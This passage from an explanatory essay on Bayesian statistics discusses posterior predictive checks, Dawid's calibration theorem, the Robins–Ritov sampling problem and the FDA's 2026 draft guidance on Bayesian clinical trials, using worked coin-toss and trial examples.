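3. Record a chosen feature of the simulated tosses. Here it is the number of switches, the places where a success follows a failure or a failure follows a success.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and see how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one.

The real sequence has one switch. About 8.7% of the simulated sequences have one or none, which is unusual but not alarming. However, most of that 8.7% are 12 successes in a row, which can't contain a switch. A single switch is much more unusual among the simulated sequences with 9 successes, as in the real data. Only 0.9% of them have one switch, the same figure as in the earlier count of the 220 orders, and four fifths have four, five or six.

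This second check needs no prior, and a frequentist could run it unchanged. The number of successes is sufficient for θ, so the order of the results can be used to test the model. Few models let us separate the data this way, and for the rest simulation is often the only practical way to see what the model predicts.

Someone has to choose which feature to check, and the aim is to find failures that matter for the question at hand. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. The researchers measured how far each legislature favoured one party before and after redistricting, and began with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts every state by the same amount. When they graphed the fitted model against the data, the states that had not redrawn their districts followed a much steeper line than the others. They then fitted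 a model with two different slopes and found, without calculating the probability that either model was true, that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one of the model's assumptions, not as an opinion. They remark that most statisticians think their models are false, so a prior that reflected this belief would give the whole model probability 0. Since the prior affects what the fitted model predicts, checking those predictions against data can discredit the prior as well as the likelihood. But a single check can't show which of the two is wrong.

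### Using the data twice

The most common technical objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting moves the model towards the data, so the data look less surprising than they should.

The sceptic's 12 heads out of 12 show the size of the effect. Before the tosses, the sceptic gave that result a probability of 0.2%. Simulations from the sceptic's posterior, Beta(22, 10), produce it 2.3% of the time, eleven times as often. With a uniform prior, simulations from the posterior produce it 52% of the time, so the check finds nothing odd.

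A frequentist p-value should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is true, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5 instead. A statistician who rejects a model whenever its posterior predictive p-value is below 0.05 will therefore usually reject true models less than 5% of the time, but will also miss many false ones.

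In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman replies that low power only means that the model fits that feature of the data almost automatically. This seems right for the uniform prior. A model with a free success rate ought to be able to match any number of successes, so a test of it should look at the order of the outcomes. The reply is weaker for the sceptic, whose prior conflicts with 12 heads out of 12 and whose check mostly hides the conflict. Looking at graphs instead of p-values, as Gelman prefers, does not help either. According to *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), the same bias makes a graphical check hard to interpret.

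*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) proposes repairing the p-value by calibrating it with a second round of simulation. The statistician repeatedly draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a data set, and computes its posterior predictive p-value. The corrected p-value is the share of these p-values that are at least as small as the one from the real data. Under the sceptic's prior, only 12 heads out of 12 gives a p-value as low as 2.3%, and that happens 0.2% of the time, so the corrected p-value is the same as Box's number.

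Another repair is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proves that under certain assumptions this controls the Type I error rate. In one setting with unlimited data, the holdout check is certain to reject a false model that the recalibrated checks fail to reject. When data are scarce, though, splitting them can weaken the test. If the statistician fits the model to the first six tosses, all successes, the posterior is Beta(7, 1), and the probability of three or fewer successes in the other six is 7.0%. That is much weaker evidence against the model than the 0.9% from counting switches in the whole sequence.

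### Should the alternatives have been on the list?

Strict Bayesians have a more basic objection, which Gelman and Shalizi quote from the statistician Mark Schervish. If the list contains every probability model someone would consider, they can't reject the whole list without giving up on probability models. If they would consider others, those should have been on the list from the start.

This is good advice when somebody has thought of the alternative. Suppose that Ann gives 99% to the usual model, with a uniform prior for θ, and 1% to a "sticky" model. In the sticky model, the first toss is fair and each later toss repeats the one before with some fixed probability, which also has a uniform prior. Nine successes followed by three failures have probability 1/2,860 under the usual model and 1/264 under the sticky model, which is 10.8 times as high. Her probability for the sticky model therefore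 rises from 1% to about 10%. She has compared the two models by Bayes' theorem, without using a p-value.

Some Bayesians have concluded that the list should be enormous. In his memoir *5 enigmatic eighties*, the statistician Leonard (2021) attributes to Savage and Lindley the maxim that a model should be "as big as an elephant". He complains that economists who followed it built models with some parameters they could not identify from their data.

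Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be right, and that scientists often know a theory is in trouble before they have another. By 1900 physicists had found enough anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, to see that something in Newtonian physics had to change, though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. When scientists do have an alternative, Gelman and Shalizi would rather build one larger model that contains both theories than calculate the probability of each.

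The objection is right that there is a drawback. A statistician who thinks of the sticky model only after seeing the single switch has let the data influence its prior probability. This is Senn's return to the drawing board, and the statistician can no longer claim that coherence justifies the final posterior. That drawback seems worth accepting for a statistician who doubts that the first list was complete.

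### What a coherent forecaster must expect

Model checks compare one data set with a model's predictions. When a forecaster gives probabilities every day, they can be compared with a long record, and in this case the theory of coherence has an odd consequence.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid imagined a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns what happened, and conditionalises before giving the next forecast. To test the forecasts, someone picks out a set of days. The rule for including a day may use anything known the day before but not that day's weather, much like von Mises' place selections. For example, the rule could pick every day with a forecast close to 30%. Let π be the average forecast on the first k days picked, and p the proportion of them on which it rained. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim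 that, if the test set grows for ever, p − π shrinks to zero.

This is because the forecaster considers each forecast a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. On any selected day, whatever happened earlier, the outcome minus the forecast has expected value zero under the forecaster's probabilities. The differences add up like winnings from a long series of small fair bets, and the average winnings per bet tend to zero.

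So coherent forecasters are certain that they will turn out to be calibrated. Dawid thought this was destructive for the theory. Suppose the forecaster also names a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above their medians. The forecaster believed each temperature had an even chance of being above its median, regardless of the earlier ones, so by the forecaster's own probabilities the chance of such a lopsided record was less than one in a billion. Any sensible person would conclude that the medians were too low and raise them. A coherent forecaster can't, because the forecasts are already supposed to take the whole past record into account.

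The forecaster's certainty depends on hearing the results. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without such feedback, a person who regards a set of events as exchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent. For example, Ann thinks the coin's rate is either 0.25 or 0.75. If she has to write down all her forecasts before the first toss, she will write 0.5 every time, even though she is sure that the frequency of heads will be near 0.25 or 0.75.

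Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior can guarantee calibration whatever happens. The difficulty is clear if it rains on exactly those days when the forecast probability of rain is 50% or less. It then rains on every such day, although the average forecast for those days is at most 50%.

Dawid also considered a forecaster who uses a model with unknown parameters. If the model is correct and the prior rules out no parameter value, the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated in fact as well as in the forecaster's opinion. An apparent failure of calibration therefore discredits the whole model, so checking calibration is another way to test the model.

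The choice of test set matters here too. A forecaster might assume independent tosses and use the rule of succession to forecast a coin that repeats its previous result three times in four. In the long run half the tosses are heads and the forecasts settle at 0.5, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Dawid suggests selecting only the tosses that follow a head. Three quarters of those are heads, but the forecasts for them are still about 0.5, so the assumption of independence fails the test.

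In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984), the American statistician Donald Rubin argued that applied Bayesians should use frequency calculations as well as Bayes' theorem, rather than settle on one model in advance and rely on the theorem alone. Posterior predictive checks come from that paper. Another such calculation is to find how often a method's conclusions would be right if the assumptions were somewhat different. For example, the analyst with a uniform prior gave a probability of 0.954 to a conclusion that was true of only 86% of the factory's coins with 9 heads.

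Rubin was still making the case in 2019, in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*. He argues that Bayesian methods are much better than frequentist principles at generating sensible procedures for complicated problems, such as surveys with missing answers. But he thinks statisticians should still evaluate the results by frequentist standards, including coverage, because Bayesian models, like all models, are oversimplified. This position, often called calibrated Bayes, requires no particular view of what a probability is, but someone must specify which repetitions to use when evaluating a procedure.

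### The Robins–Ritov problem

Good performance over repetitions and fidelity to a prior sometimes seem to conflict. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example in 1997, and *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) returns to it. The example is a survey in which some people are more likely than others to be questioned, but it works just as well with coins.

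A warehouse holds a million bent coins, each with its own success rate, and a statistician wants to know the average rate. A machine picks 8,000 coins at random, hardly ever picking the same one twice, and tosses each at most once. Half the coins in the warehouse have a label that gives them a 3/4 chance of being tossed when picked, and the other half have a label that gives them a 1/4 chance. The table shows the expected counts for two possible warehouses.

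| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of coins labelled 3/4 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Success rate of coins labelled 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Average success rate | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Coins tossed | 3,000 + 1,000 | 3,000 + 1,000 |
| Heads | 1,875 + 625 = 2,500 | 2,250 + 250 = 2,500 |

Frequentists have a simple solution, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each head by the probability that the machine would toss that coin. A head from a coin labelled 1/4 counts as four, because on average the machine leaves three such coins untossed for each one it tosses. In warehouse A the total is 1,875/0.75 + 625/0.25 = 5,000, and the estimate is 5,000/8,000 = 0.625. In warehouse B the total is 2,250/0.75 + 250/0.25 = 4,000, and the estimate is 4,000/8,000 = 0.5. Both answers are correct, and the method requires no assumptions about how the coins' success rates vary.

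The tossing probabilities enter the likelihood only as a constant factor, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. If a Bayesian thinks the coins' rates come from a common distribution and are unrelated to the labels, the posterior depends only on the coins that the machine tossed. Of those 4,000 coins, 2,500 gave heads, so the estimate is close to 0.625 in both warehouses. In warehouse B the estimate will stay near 0.625 however many coins the machine picks.

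In both warehouses the machine tosses half the coins it picks, and five eighths of the tossed coins land heads, so nobody could tell the warehouses apart without the labels. A method whose answer doesn't depend on the labels must therefore be wrong in at least one warehouse. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Ritov concluded that this problem affects every method that obeys the likelihood principle, including Bayesian estimation with independent priors for the success rates and the tossing probabilities.

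The obvious Bayesian answer is to change the prior. Over a million coins, treating the rates as unrelated to the labels is a very strong opinion, even though it may look like ignorance. Each label covers half a million coins, so under that prior the average rates of the two groups almost certainly agree to within a few thousandths. In warehouse B they differ by 0.5. A statistician who thinks such a difference is possible should use a prior that allows it. A prior with a separate unknown average for each label gives estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, and an overall average of 0.5.

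Ritov and colleagues reply that the original prior can be quite reasonable. They describe a statistician who wants to know what share of a university's students are firstborn, and who forms an opinion before learning how likely the university was to sample each student. It is hard to see why learning those probabilities should change that opinion. But a statistician who even suspects that the university's choices had something to do with family circumstances can no longer be nearly certain that the sampling probabilities are unrelated to being firstborn.

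A prior that allows for a connection is harder to write down when every coin has a different tossing probability. Building on work by Harmeling and Toussaint, Ritov and colleagues construct one in which a coin's expected rate depends on the reciprocal of its tossing probability, and its posterior gives nearly the same estimate as the Horvitz–Thompson method. They find that a similar proposal by Li works only if the tossed coins have the same average rate as all the coins, which is what is in doubt. However, their own prior gives wrong answers to other questions about the same warehouse, such as the average rate among coins with a high tossing probability, no matter how much data there are.

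They distinguish two kinds of Bayesian. One treats the prior as an opinion and does not choose it to reproduce a frequentist estimate. The other treats the prior as a device for producing good procedures, and can use the tailored prior but must expect to need a different one for the next question. Neither position is self-contradictory. Ritov and colleagues extend Doob's theorem to show that where a suitable frequentist estimator exists, the Bayesian estimate converges on the truth just as fast, except on a set of cases to which the prior gives probability zero. With a million coins, though, such a set can include ordinary warehouses.

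### A regulator that allows both readings

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft recommendations for trials of medicines whose main conclusions rest on Bayesian methods. They were still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and even a final version would not bind companies. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), the main message is that companies have to justify their priors and criteria for success and show in advance how the design is likely to perform, not merely that "Bayes is allowed".

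The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) usually defines success as a posterior probability above some threshold:

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. It describes three ways of choosing the thresholds.

**Calibration to the Type I error rate.** The company chooses c so that an ineffective drug would succeed no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual one-sided limit in frequentist trials. For example, a trial might enroll 12 patients with a disease from which half of patients recover without treatment. With a uniform prior for the recovery rate θ, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 0.954 after 9 recoveries and 0.989 after 10. If c is 0.975, the trial needs 10 recoveries to succeed, which would happen 1.9% of the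 time with an ineffective drug.

If the researchers also look at the results after six patients, and stop if the probability exceeds 0.975, six recoveries out of six are enough. A useless drug then succeeds 3.0% of the time. Raising c to 0.99 lowers the rate to 1.7%. The extra look therefore calls for a higher threshold, even though it doesn't change the posterior. The FDA suggests this approach for complicated designs that adapt as results come in, and for priors that carry little information.

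If the prior accurately summarises the state of belief before the trial, the posterior can be interpreted directly. A posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works means a probability of 0.02 that it does not, and the question is whether 0.02 is small enough in the circumstances.

The thresholds can also depend on how bad each mistake would be. If approving a useless drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting an effective one, the regulator minimizes expected loss by approving only when the probability that the drug works is above 0.95. For a deadly disease with no other treatment, the ratio might be 4 and the threshold 0.8.

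The first two approaches conflict when a trial borrows information from earlier ones. The FDA gives the example of drugs for children that companies have already tested in adults. Suppose 30 of 40 adults recovered. If the children's trial counted the adults in full, their data alone would give a probability of about 0.999 that θ exceeds 0.5, so the children's results would hardly matter. The FDA therefore expects companies to discount such data. If each adult counts as a tenth of a patient, a uniform prior becomes Beta(4, 2). Nine recoveries among 12 children then give a posterior probability of 0.9755, just above the threshold of 0.975. Without the adult data, the trial would have needed 10 recoveries.

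But a drug that does nothing for children produces nine or more recoveries 7.3% of the time. To get back below 2.5%, the company would have to raise c until the trial needed 10 recoveries again, which would cancel the effect of borrowing. The draft therefore says that the usual limit may not be appropriate for trials that borrow. The company and the regulator can agree to drop it, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, based partly on a Bayesian analysis that combined the main trial with an earlier one.

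The draft also points out that "false positive" has two meanings. The frequentist false positive rate is the share of useless drugs whose trials succeed, while the Bayesian one is the share of successful trials that tested useless drugs. The two can differ as much as they did in the mammogram problem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 trials, each of a different drug, with a Type I error rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. If 100 of the drugs work, about 80 of them succeed, along with 22 or 23 useless ones, so 22% of the successes are false. If 500 of the drugs work, 3% are false.

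For trials that do not limit the Type I error rate, the FDA suggests simulating this second quantity. The company draws treatment effects from a prior, simulates a trial for each, and counts how many of the successful trials tested a drug that works. In the draft, the FDA asks for several such priors, including pessimistic ones, because more than one will be plausible. These can differ from the prior the company uses to analyse the real trial, so the simulations also show how often its conclusions would be wrong if its own prior were mistaken.
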